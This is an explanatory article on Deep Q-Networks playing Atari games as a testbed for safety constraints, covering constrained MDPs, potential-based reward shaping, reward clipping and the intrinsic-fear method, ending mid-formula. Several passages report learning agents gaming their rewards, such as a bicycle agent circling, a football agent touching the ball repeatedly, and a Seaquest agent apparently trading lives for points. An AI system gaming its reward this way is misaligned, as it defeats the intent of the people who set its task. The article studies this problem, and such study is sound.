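# Deep Q-Networks on Atari games as a test of safety constraints and reward shaping

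## Deep Q-Networks, Atari games and what counts as a safety constraint

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a program that learns to play a video game by trial and error, using only the screen image and the score. It uses a neural network to estimate how many points are likely to follow each available move. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the method in 2013 and tested it on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The work became one of the founding results of deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which neural networks learn from rewards.

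A DQN learns whatever raises the score. Since 2016, researchers have also used this kind of agent to test whether a system that learns by trial and error can follow a rule, such as never letting a gun overheat or never driving into another car. A reliable way to make such a system follow rules would be valuable because errors that are harmless in a game can be serious on a robot. How much researchers can learn about this from a game depends on how the agent learns and, even more, on what they count as a violation.

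### How the network learns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the agent finds itself in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$; the environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In an Atari game the reward is the change in the score. The agent needs a policy, meaning a rule for picking actions, that makes the discounted return large:

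$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the step at which the game ends and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point scored now.

The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can reach after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It obeys the Bellman equation:

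$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of a move is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move in the next state $s'$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would not need to plan, because it could look up the value of each move and choose the highest.

Atari games have too many possible screens to store a value for each in a table, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, approximated $Q^*$ with a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition. Its input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single screen would not show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs a Q-value for every legal action in one pass.

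Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the network to shrink a squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

If the episode ends at that step, the target $y$ is $r$. Otherwise, $y$ depends partly on the network's own estimates, so errors can compound, and earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had sometimes diverged.

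The 2013 remedy was a replay buffer, which stores the most recent million frames of experience. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and every update draws 32 entries at random. Neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so they make poor training data when used in sequence. The agent's current policy also affects which data it collects next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent whose best move is currently to the left will collect data mostly from the left-hand side, and if its preferred move changes to the right, the data will shift to the right too. Drawing at random from a long history reduces both problems.

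The better-known 2015 version added the second stabiliser. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe it as a second network that supplies the estimates inside $y$ and is updated less often than the first. It is now usually called the target network, and its weights are the $\theta^-$ in the formula. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the current weights.

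Finally, the agent has to explore, so with probability $\varepsilon$ it ignores its estimates and makes a random move. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the rest of training. An agent that decides on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second makes 15 decisions a second, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it makes about 1.5 random moves a second. It will therefore often break any rule that a single random move can break.

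An example with invented numbers shows how a DQN updates its estimates. Suppose an agent in Space Invaders fires, hits an invader and receives a reward of 1. The network had valued firing in that state at 5.0. For the next state, the target network gives 4.2 for moving left, 4.6 for moving right and 4.4 for firing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 4.6 = 5.554$ and the error is 0.554. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for firing slightly; a step of a tenth of the error would bring it to about 5.055. Updating a table would change only that entry, but a network uses the same weights for every screen, so the estimates for similar-looking screens change too, including some where firing is a mistake.

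Now suppose the shot comes too late, an invader destroys the player's ship, and the reward is 0. If the experimenter ends the training episode at each lost life, there is no next state, so the target is 0 and the error is −5.0. If the episode continues until all lives are lost, the next state contains a new ship. If the best value in that state is, say, 4.4, the target is $0.99 \times 4.4 = 4.356$ and the error is −0.644, about an eighth as large.

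A plain DQN represents danger only as points it will fail to earn, and how many points that is depends on whether training episodes end at each lost life or only at game over. The 2015 DQN ended training episodes at each lost life, but its test games ran to the end. Machado and colleagues recommend using the game-over signal alone. They note that this makes it hard for agents to learn what a life is worth, but also that the life signal can hurt performance and is game-specific information. Anyone comparing how often two agents die should check this setting first.

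The 2013 agent trained on 10 million frames and played seven games, using the same network design and settings for each. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would suit all the games. Their agent beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

### The console, the emulator and chance

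Nearly all this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on Stella, an open-source Atari emulator. The emulated console has only 128 bytes of working memory, a screen 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and a palette of 128 colours. A joystick with nine positions and one button gives 18 possible actions, though many games use fewer. Games that ran at 60 frames a second on a television ran at up to 6,000 in the emulator on 2012 hardware.

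ALE turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem by extracting the score and detecting when the game is over. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) reports that ALE reads just two fixed memory addresses during play, one for the score and one for the number of lives. ALE does not signal when a gun overheats or a player steps off the court, so researchers who want to forbid such events have to write their own detectors, which often look for pixels of a certain colour in a certain place.

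ALE can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later. A program can therefore try a move, see what happens and take it back, which no robot can do. But Bellemare and colleagues calculated that searching every sequence of actions over one second of play would take about $10^{75}$ simulated steps. With one decision every five frames and a budget of at most 100,000 simulation steps per frame, exhaustive search reached about a third of a second ahead. That was enough in many games to dodge an immediate death and collect nearby points, but far too short for Seaquest, in which a submarine has to pick up swimmers and surface before its oxygen runs out.

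Atari games are also deterministic. The console had no source of random numbers, and in the original ALE the same actions from the same start always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that records every history it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally varies it. Some of the same researchers had found in earlier work that the Brute outscored the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

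Their remedy was sticky actions. At every frame, with probability $\varsigma$ (they used 0.25), the emulator repeats the previous action in place of the one the agent has just chosen:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They trained the Brute and a DQN for 50 million frames with and without this disturbance, and averaged the scores of the last 100 training games.

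| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed while the DQN's hardly changed, which is good evidence that the DQN was responding to what was on the screen. Similarly, an agent that has memorised one harmless sequence of actions would pass a deterministic safety test but could fail as soon as the timing changed slightly.

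Researchers also add randomness in other ways. With no-op starts, the emulator sends a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, before the agent takes over. The rest of the game stays deterministic, the no-ops have no effect in Freeway, and Machado and colleagues found that methods like the Brute still perform well. Human starts, which place the agent in positions from a person's game, have the same weakness. Random frame skips hold each action for a varying number of frames. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists two to four frames for the older settings, though Giacobbe and Kroening give three to five. Replacing some actions with random ones is cruder still. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and one wrong hop means a fall, a random replacement can send the agent off the edge, whereas under sticky actions it can usually stop in time by releasing the joystick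 early.

The choice among these determines what a safety check can prove. If a trained agent is deterministic and the only randomness is which of 30 possible starts it gets, then 30 runs cover every case, and if none breaks the rule, the agent is proven to follow it in that setting. Sticky actions make it impossible to test every case, because the emulator can in principle repeat an old action any number of times. The chance that an old action replaces a new one for all four frames of a decision is $0.25^4$, or 1 in 256, so an agent that changed its action at every decision would lose one completely about every 17 seconds. Thirty clean runs under sticky actions are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in nearly one run out of ten.

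The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains ALE, registers two standard versions of each game. One uses 25% stickiness and has the agent make a decision every fourth frame. The other, which the Foundation describes as the most popular, has no stickiness. The Foundation cautions that this difference can affect scores, and it can presumably affect violation counts too.

### Atari agents after 2015

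Atari agents have improved greatly since DQN. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) changed only how the learner samples past experience from its buffer, and the resulting agent beat the ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games. Rainbow (2018) combined several such improvements, MuZero (2020) learned a model of each game and planned with it, and DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual set. Researchers then turned to reducing the amount of experience an agent needs. The usual DQN training run of 200 million frames is about 38 days of continuous play. In 2023, an agent called BBF reached roughly human-level scores on a smaller set of games after about two hours of play. A high Atari score is therefore no longer notable in itself, and DQN is now used mainly as a baseline and a source of components for other agents. In *Physical Atari* (2026), Javed,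 Modayil and colleagues have a robot play the games with a real joystick. They chose ALE because researchers already understand how learning algorithms perform on it in simulation. Their learner keeps DQN's replay buffer, target network and occasional random moves, but changes the network and its inputs considerably. ALE is also still being developed. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) record a new version on 29 May 2026 that can run batches of games on graphics processors and single games in a web browser.

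### Constraints and costs

To ask whether an agent is safe, one needs something to measure besides the reward. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary kind a cost $c_t$, typically 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and a limit $d$ on how much cost the policy $\pi$ may run up on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

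With a limit $d$, nobody has to decide in advance how many points a violation is worth, which is notoriously hard to set by hand. A person can state and defend the limit, and the algorithm can look for the best score within it.

Papers in this literature use "safe" for different aims, and experiments with different aims often appear side by side as if they measured the same thing. The constrained process as written limits only the expected cost. Suppose a driving game has a cost of 1 per crash, a limit of half a crash per race, and no discounting. A policy that crashes once in every second race meets the limit, but so does one that drives 99 races without crashing and crashes 50 times in the hundredth. That may be acceptable if crashes cause only minor damage, but if they are collisions with people, meeting the limit is clearly not what anyone means by safe.

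A stricter aim is **no violation in any run** of the trained agent. Giacobbe and Kroening take this view, pointing out that researchers train and rank agents by average performance, while safety-critical uses require a worst-case guarantee. In theory, the stricter aim is the special case $d = 0$, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, learning algorithms estimate expected costs from samples and meet their limits only approximately, so an agent trained with $d = 0$ can still commit violations.

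Neither aim covers what happens during training. An agent that crashes 100,000 times before learning a flawless policy satisfies both, which is acceptable in an emulator but not on a road. The most demanding aim is therefore **no violation even during training**. A plain DQN cannot meet it in any game where its random early moves can do harm, because it discovers that a state is bad by entering it. The warning has to come from something other than the agent's own experience, such as a person who watches and intervenes or a program that runs the emulator ahead to check for harm.

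Some researchers settle for a weaker version that they can measure. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to maximise reward while minimising the total number of violations across training and deployment. An agent can do well on this measure and still break its rule thousands of times.

Reporting habits can blur these aims further. The researchers who evaluated the 2015 DQN tested its policy at intervals during training, then retested the best one and reported that result. Machado and colleagues object that this hides instability, since a learner can reach a good policy and then lose it, and they prefer to report the average over the last training games. A safety figure for a hand-picked policy has the same defect. It may support a claim about the agent someone would deploy, but it doesn't show what happened during training.

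### The case for Atari, and the case against

Some of the reasons for testing safety on Atari are practical. An agent can lose ten thousand game lives in an afternoon without hurting anyone, so researchers can let a safety method fail until they understand why. They can also rewind the emulator to the moment before a violation to see whether any move would have prevented it. Published scores for dozens of agents let them check whether a safety method has severely hurt the agent's performance.

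Atari games also vary in their rules. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to resemble practical situations, and made by an independent party, so that no experimenter could tailor the problem to the method. Atari games meet all three criteria. Their dangers also differ widely. Some require the player to react within a few frames, while others result from a decision made hundreds of frames earlier.

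An obvious objection to testing safety on Atari games is that nothing in them is dangerous. An overheated gun, for example, is a few purple pixels. Researchers have to stipulate every constraint, so the argument from independence fails here. The games' designers wrote the scoring rules in the 1970s and 1980s, but the experimenters write the safety rules. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 of these and call their selection "highly subjective". One rule counts missing a strike in Bowling as unsafe, which is hard to see as a matter of safety.

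A stipulated rule that only forbids things can often be satisfied by doing nothing, so a violation count means little without the score. For example, a player can avoid overheating a gun by never firing it. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, their learning agents did worse than a baseline that took no action, which lost no points because it effectively did not play. In Tennis, an agent can put off defeat forever by never serving.

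Obeying other rules tends to raise the score. Staying alive, for example, usually lets a player earn more points, so an agent that obeys that rule may simply be a better player. Goodall and Belardinelli say that reward and constraints were probably well aligned in the games they used, and that this will not always hold. A safety method faces a harder test when breaking the rule would earn the agent more points.

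Purpose-built suites address that case directly. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, a simulated robot (a point-like vehicle, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged walker) has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a space scattered with hazardous zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes each episode. The suite reports costs separately from rewards, and because the hazards lie in the space the robot has to cross, the fastest route tends to incur costs. In 2023 a group at Peking University published Safety-Gymnasium, a maintained successor to Safety Gym with more kinds of robot, tasks that rely on camera images alone, and tasks for several agents.

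Researchers stipulate the costs in these suites, as they do in Atari, and the damage is only simulated. OpenAI's own benchmark runs allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which is a direct limit on expected cost. Still, moving towards a target while avoiding hazards is much closer to what a mobile robot does than shooting down spaceships is. The suites also use continuous motor commands. A DQN picks the best action from a finite list and cannot produce such commands without modification, so most published work on Safety Gym uses other algorithms. Atari's discrete joystick actions are therefore a reason to keep using it to study DQN agents in particular.

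Goodall and Belardinelli had a different reason. They acknowledge that Safety Gym is the more standard benchmark, and prefer Atari because earlier work on the same kind of safety method had used it and because it offers a richer set of constraints and of behaviours that an agent must learn to satisfy them. Their rule for Seaquest illustrates the point:

$$(\text{surface} \Rightarrow \text{diver}) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{hit} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{out-of-oxygen}$$

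The submarine may surface only with a rescued diver on board, must not be hit, and must not run out of air. An agent has to find a diver before its air runs low, so it cannot obey these rules just by avoiding marked areas, and staying still eventually breaks them. Little in the original Safety Gym requires an agent to act in order to stay safe.

The preference seems reasonable for a researcher testing whether a method copes with many kinds of rule, but less so for one studying how it trades safety against speed in a moving machine. Atari games have a defect for the second purpose, whatever constraint is chosen, because the game changes only after the agent responds. Javed and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks work this way, like turn-based games, whereas the physical world keeps changing before the agent responds.

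Failure on Atari is also stronger evidence about a safety method than success. If a method cannot stop an agent from overheating a gun, even with a detector that marks every violation and an emulator it can query at any time, there is little reason to trust it with a robot arm, where it would have neither. A method that succeeds on Atari may depend on the detector and the emulator.

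## Penalties added to the reward

The simplest way to make a learning agent follow a rule is to take points away whenever it breaks the rule. The experimenter leaves the learning algorithm as it is and changes only the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Reward shaping adds a term $F$, either a penalty for danger or a bonus for progress, to the reward. Much of the theory concerns bonuses, because many tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent making random moves learns almost nothing. In Freeway, for example, the player scores only when a chicken gets all the way across a busy road.

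A badly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

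Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the bicycle problem with a small numerical example. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a forward move between positions gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring positions gains 1 point per round trip. If episodes can go on forever and later points count in full, the agent scores more by shuttling than by reaching the goal.

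Attaching the bonus to positions instead of moves fixes this problem. Suppose the four positions have the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each move earns the new position's value minus the old one's. A move forward then adds 3 and a move back subtracts 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. They start from any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and set

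$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this does to the return, add up the shaped rewards along a path from $s_0$ to $s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) \;-\; \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in the middle of the path contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel, and only the terms for the first and last states remain. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does next. If the task never ends, $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero and the last state's term disappears. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

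The Bellman equation leads to the same result. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for the original task and rearrange:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and its solution is $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action, subtracting it does not change which action has the highest value in each state.

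The theorem requires that the potential be bounded and depend on the state alone, and that the shaping term use the same $\gamma$ as the task. If $\gamma = 1$, every policy must also eventually reach an end state in which no more reward is available. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any added term that lacks this form may make a worse policy look best.

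A potential can change the speed of learning. Ideally, $\Phi(s)$ equals the true best value of each state, so the best value in the shaped task is zero everywhere, which is easy to learn. For a learner that stores its values in a table, shaping with a potential is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the benefit depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising every potential by 100 lowers each shaping reward by 1. This doesn't change the best policy, but it can change which moves look promising early in training.

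Atari games end, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent starts from a state with a potential of zero and chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. The same reversal happens for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

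His solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if a time limit ended it. The two endings are then worth 0 and 100 again. Setting only the last move's shaping reward to zero, as he had proposed earlier, would not help, because the states just before the end could have the same unequal potentials. If a DQN's training episodes end at each lost life, an experimenter who shapes its reward also has to set the potential to zero at each of those endings.

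The theorem implies that a shaping potential can't enforce a safety rule when breaking the rule raises the score. Suppose an experimenter assigns a potential of −10 to every state in which a car is about to hit the player, and zero to all others. The agent loses about 10 points when it enters such a state and gets them back when it leaves. If the car hits the player and the episode ends, the potential must go to zero, so the last move also returns the 10 points. The potential can help the agent learn sooner that being hit lowers its score, but the policy with the best score remains the best. A penalty that enforces such a rule has to change the ranking of policies, so the theorem doesn't apply and the size of the penalty becomes important.

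### How reward clipping shrinks a penalty

A standard DQN does not preserve the size of a penalty, because it clips every reward to 1, 0 or −1. Clipping limits the size of the errors the network learns from, but Mnih and colleagues warn that their agent cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. This lowers the score somewhat in an ordinary game, and it can make a safety penalty too weak to prevent the behavior it was meant to discourage.

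Consider a driving game in which ramming another car clears the road. The experimenter subtracts 100 points for ramming. After ramming, the agent collects five points that it could not have earned otherwise, one every ten steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they are worth

$$0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30} + 0.99^{40} + 0.99^{50} \approx 3.74$$

Without clipping, ramming is worth $-100 + 3.74 = -96.26$, and an agent with accurate estimates avoids it. Clipping turns the −100 into −1, and would do the same to a penalty of 1,000. Ramming is then worth +2.74, so the agent does it. Two later points would outweigh the clipped penalty, since the first two terms add up to 1.72.

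Clipping the sum of the reward and the shaping term also breaks the cancellation behind the theorem. Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is a player's height on a ladder with five rungs. The shaping term is +1 for each rung climbed and −5 for jumping from the top to the ground, so a round trip adds up to zero. After clipping, the climb still adds 5 but the jump subtracts only 1, so the agent gains 4 points per round trip, as in the example of the circling bicycle. Mnih and colleagues' exact rule can also distort small terms, because it sets every positive reward to 1. A shaping bonus of 0.01 would become 1, whereas limiting rewards to the range from −1 to +1 would leave it unchanged.

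An experimenter can avoid both problems by clipping the game's own reward first and adding the shaping term afterwards. Potential-based terms then cancel as they should, although they preserve the best policy for the clipped game. A penalty of 100 added this way keeps its size, but it brings back the large errors that clipping was meant to prevent. Under DQN's squared loss, an error of 100 produces a gradient a hundred times as large as an error of 1. A few such updates may also lower the network's estimates for harmless screens that look like the penalized ones.

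In the driving example, a penalty of 4 would have been enough. Experimenters can rarely work out a sufficient penalty in advance, because it depends on how many points the agent could gain from a violation, and the agent has not learned to play yet. Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the weight of the penalty during training. Other methods learn the reward from people's judgements, so that researchers don't have to set the numbers by hand.

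### Intrinsic fear

Even a penalty of the right size may stop working. A DQN learns from a buffer of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of one, and the old examples eventually drop out of the buffer. The training data then no longer keeps its value estimates for catastrophic states low, so they can drift upwards as the network learns about other states, until the agent tries the catastrophic action again. A tabular learner would not have this problem because it updates each entry separately. Keeping all past experience would not help a DQN much, since catastrophes would become an ever smaller share of it.

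Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, tried to solve this with a second network, an idea they had first put forward in 2016. This "fear model" $F_\phi$ looks at a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It has the same design as the DQN except for its output layer. The DQN's target becomes

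$$y = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - \lambda\,F_\phi(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the fear model outputs 0.8 for the next state, the target falls by 0.4. When an episode ends, the target is the last reward minus $\lambda$. The experimenter raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero, because Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable that way.

The fear model's labels come from the agent's accidents. The experimenter chooses a fear radius $k$. When a catastrophe happens, the last $k$ states before it go into a danger buffer, and the episode's earlier states go into a safe buffer. With a radius of 5 and a death at step 200, the last five states count as dangerous and the other 195 as safe. If the episode lasted fewer than $k$ steps, all its states count as dangerous. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its examples from each buffer.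 The danger buffer keeps its contents throughout training, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare. The fear model therefore continues to train on old accidents after they have been dropped from the DQN's own buffer.

These labels are crude because a state six steps before a crash counts as safe even if the crash was already unavoidable, while a state five steps before it counts as dangerous even if the mistake came later. Drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer also inflates the fear model's output. In the example above, only 2.5% of the states were dangerous, but a model that could not tell dangerous states from safe ones would output 0.5 for all of them. The output is therefore better read as a danger score than as a probability.

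The fear penalty is not a difference of potentials, so it doesn't cancel along a path and it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues therefore prove a limit on how much reward it can cost. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward per step under policy $\pi$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the original task, $\tilde\pi$ the best policy once the penalty applies, and $p$ the probability that $\pi^*$ is in a danger state. Then

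$$J(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \lambda p$$

The result holds because $\pi^*$ loses at most $\lambda p$ to penalties in the penalised task. Since $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy in that task, it scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ there, and removing the penalties cannot lower its score.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a best policy that spends a fraction $p = 1\%$ of its time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 points per step. If the agent earns a point every 20 steps, that is up to a tenth of its score. With $\lambda = 40$, which Lipton and colleagues used in one of their toy tasks, the bound rises to 0.4 out of a maximum of 1. Once $p$ reaches 2.5%, the bound reaches that maximum and no longer limits the loss.

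Their second theorem covers a fear model that makes mistakes. It compares an agent that learns from such a model with one that learns from a perfect model, and allows the agent to plan with a smaller discount factor $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in return is of the order

$$\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\cdot\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{N} \;+\; \frac{\gamma-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}$$

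Here $N$ is the number of labelled states and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. If $\gamma_{\text{plan}} = \gamma$, the second part is zero and the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. But the proof contains a constant of 3,200, so for a network with a VC dimension of 100,000, its limit on the fear model's error rate falls below 100% only after 320 million labelled states. The proof also assumes that the labelled states resemble those the final policy will visit, and an appendix adds a further error term because the policy keeps changing.

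Both theorems limit lost reward, but neither quantifies how many catastrophes an agent will cause. Rearranging the first shows that, with a perfect fear model, $\tilde\pi$ spends no more time in danger than $\pi^*$ does. That is reassuring only if the policy with the best score is safe, and it applies to an optimal policy, whereas a DQN in training usually has a worse one.

### Intrinsic fear in toy tasks and Atari games

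Lipton and colleagues designed a toy task, Adventure Seeker, to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step, with random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases to the right, but a player who goes below 0 or above 1 falls off and the episode ends. The correct policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN learns this quickly, but with further training it periodically collapses into always moving right and falls off.

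Every intrinsic-fear agent stopped falling off within 14 runs when the fear radius was 5 and the fear factor reached 40 after 1,000 steps. This is the paper's clearest success, in a task where the reward keeps rising up to the point of catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues compare the task to that of a robot barber that earns approval for an ever closer shave.

The results of intrinsic fear on Cart-Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, depended heavily on the radius. A plain DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. With a short radius, intrinsic fear was erratic, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to recover. In the good runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the DQN a graded warning.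 Lipton and colleagues then set the radius to 20, and the agents far outperformed plain DQNs. They also tried a simpler remedy, replaying catastrophic experiences more often, but it did not improve on the plain DQN.

The Atari experiments with intrinsic fear used Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In the learning curves for Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not collide with them, the intrinsic-fear agent scored more and had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN. In Freeway, the plain DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes, whereas the intrinsic-fear agent learned to cross the road. Intrinsic fear sped up learning here, since a plain DQN that Machado and colleagues trained for longer did learn to score in the game.

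In Seaquest the intrinsic-fear agent scored considerably more than the plain DQN, but its catastrophe rate was about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing that gives up lives for points. This is plausible. If the rewards were clipped in the usual way, each fish was worth 1 point. The fear penalty is at most 0.5 per step, so passing through five danger states and losing a life would add at most about 3 points of penalties. Scoring five points afterwards, one every ten steps, would be worth about 3.7 after discounting, which would more than make up for the penalties, at least until the last life.

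Alternatively, the warning may have come too late. At the usual 15 decisions a second, a radius of 5 covers a third of a second, which may be enough time to dodge a fish but not to reach the surface for oxygen. The Cart-Pole results had already shown that a radius can be too short. A run with a longer radius would help distinguish the two explanations, but Lipton and colleagues report only one setting for the Atari games.

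The Seaquest result shows that an agent can score higher without being safer. An agent that earns more points per life plays better, but if it dies at the same rate, its expected cost is unchanged, and it still exceeds any limit on that cost that the plain DQN exceeded. If researchers had published only the scores, they could have reported a success in all three games.

Deaths need to be counted per unit of playing time to show a difference between agents. Lipton and colleagues describe these games as giving the player three lives and ending on the third death, so every agent would have three deaths per completed game.

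Asteroids is better evidence because catastrophes did become less frequent there. But staying alive usually raises the score too. None of the three games was designed to test a rule that an agent could break to score more, though the Seaquest agent may have found a way to do so. Intrinsic fear also cannot keep training free of catastrophes, because the fear model has no danger states to learn from until the agent has some accidents. In another study, which compared penalties with human blocking, the penalized agent kept causing catastrophes.

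### Shaping experiments since 2025

Recent work on shaping for Atari agents has mostly gone back to potentials and to the aim of learning faster. The main obstacle is that someone has to supply the potential, and it is hard to write down by hand how promising a screen of Seaquest is. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's own current estimate:

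$$\Phi(s) = \eta\,\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The scale $\eta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The potential changes whenever the network does. The method requires changing one line of code in an existing DQN. The setup clips the game's rewards first and adds the shaping term later, when it computes the targets, so clipping does not distort the shaping.

They tested seven scales, from 0 (a plain DQN) to 10, on 40 Atari games. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, about 40 million frames, with five random seeds per setting. The experiment took roughly 1,600 days of computing on a single graphics processor. For each game they compared the plain DQN with the best of the six shaped settings. The shaped agent did more than 10% better in 21 games, more than twice as well in five, and worse in six.

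Choosing the best scale separately for each game makes the method look better than it is. If shaping had no effect, the plain DQN would still have the highest average of the seven settings in about one game in seven by chance, or 5.7 of the 40 games. Adamczyk and colleagues found six such games, so the small number of losses is no evidence that shaping helps. The size of some of the gains is better evidence, and so is the comparison across all the games, in which shaping raised the median score from 45% to 60% of the human level. A scale of about 2 worked best in that comparison, and performance fell at higher values.

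Their convergence proof does not cover these settings. It requires that each update bring any two sets of value estimates closer together. The shaped update can multiply the gap between them by as much as $|\eta| + \gamma|1+\eta|$, which is below 1 for positive scales only if

$$\eta < \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

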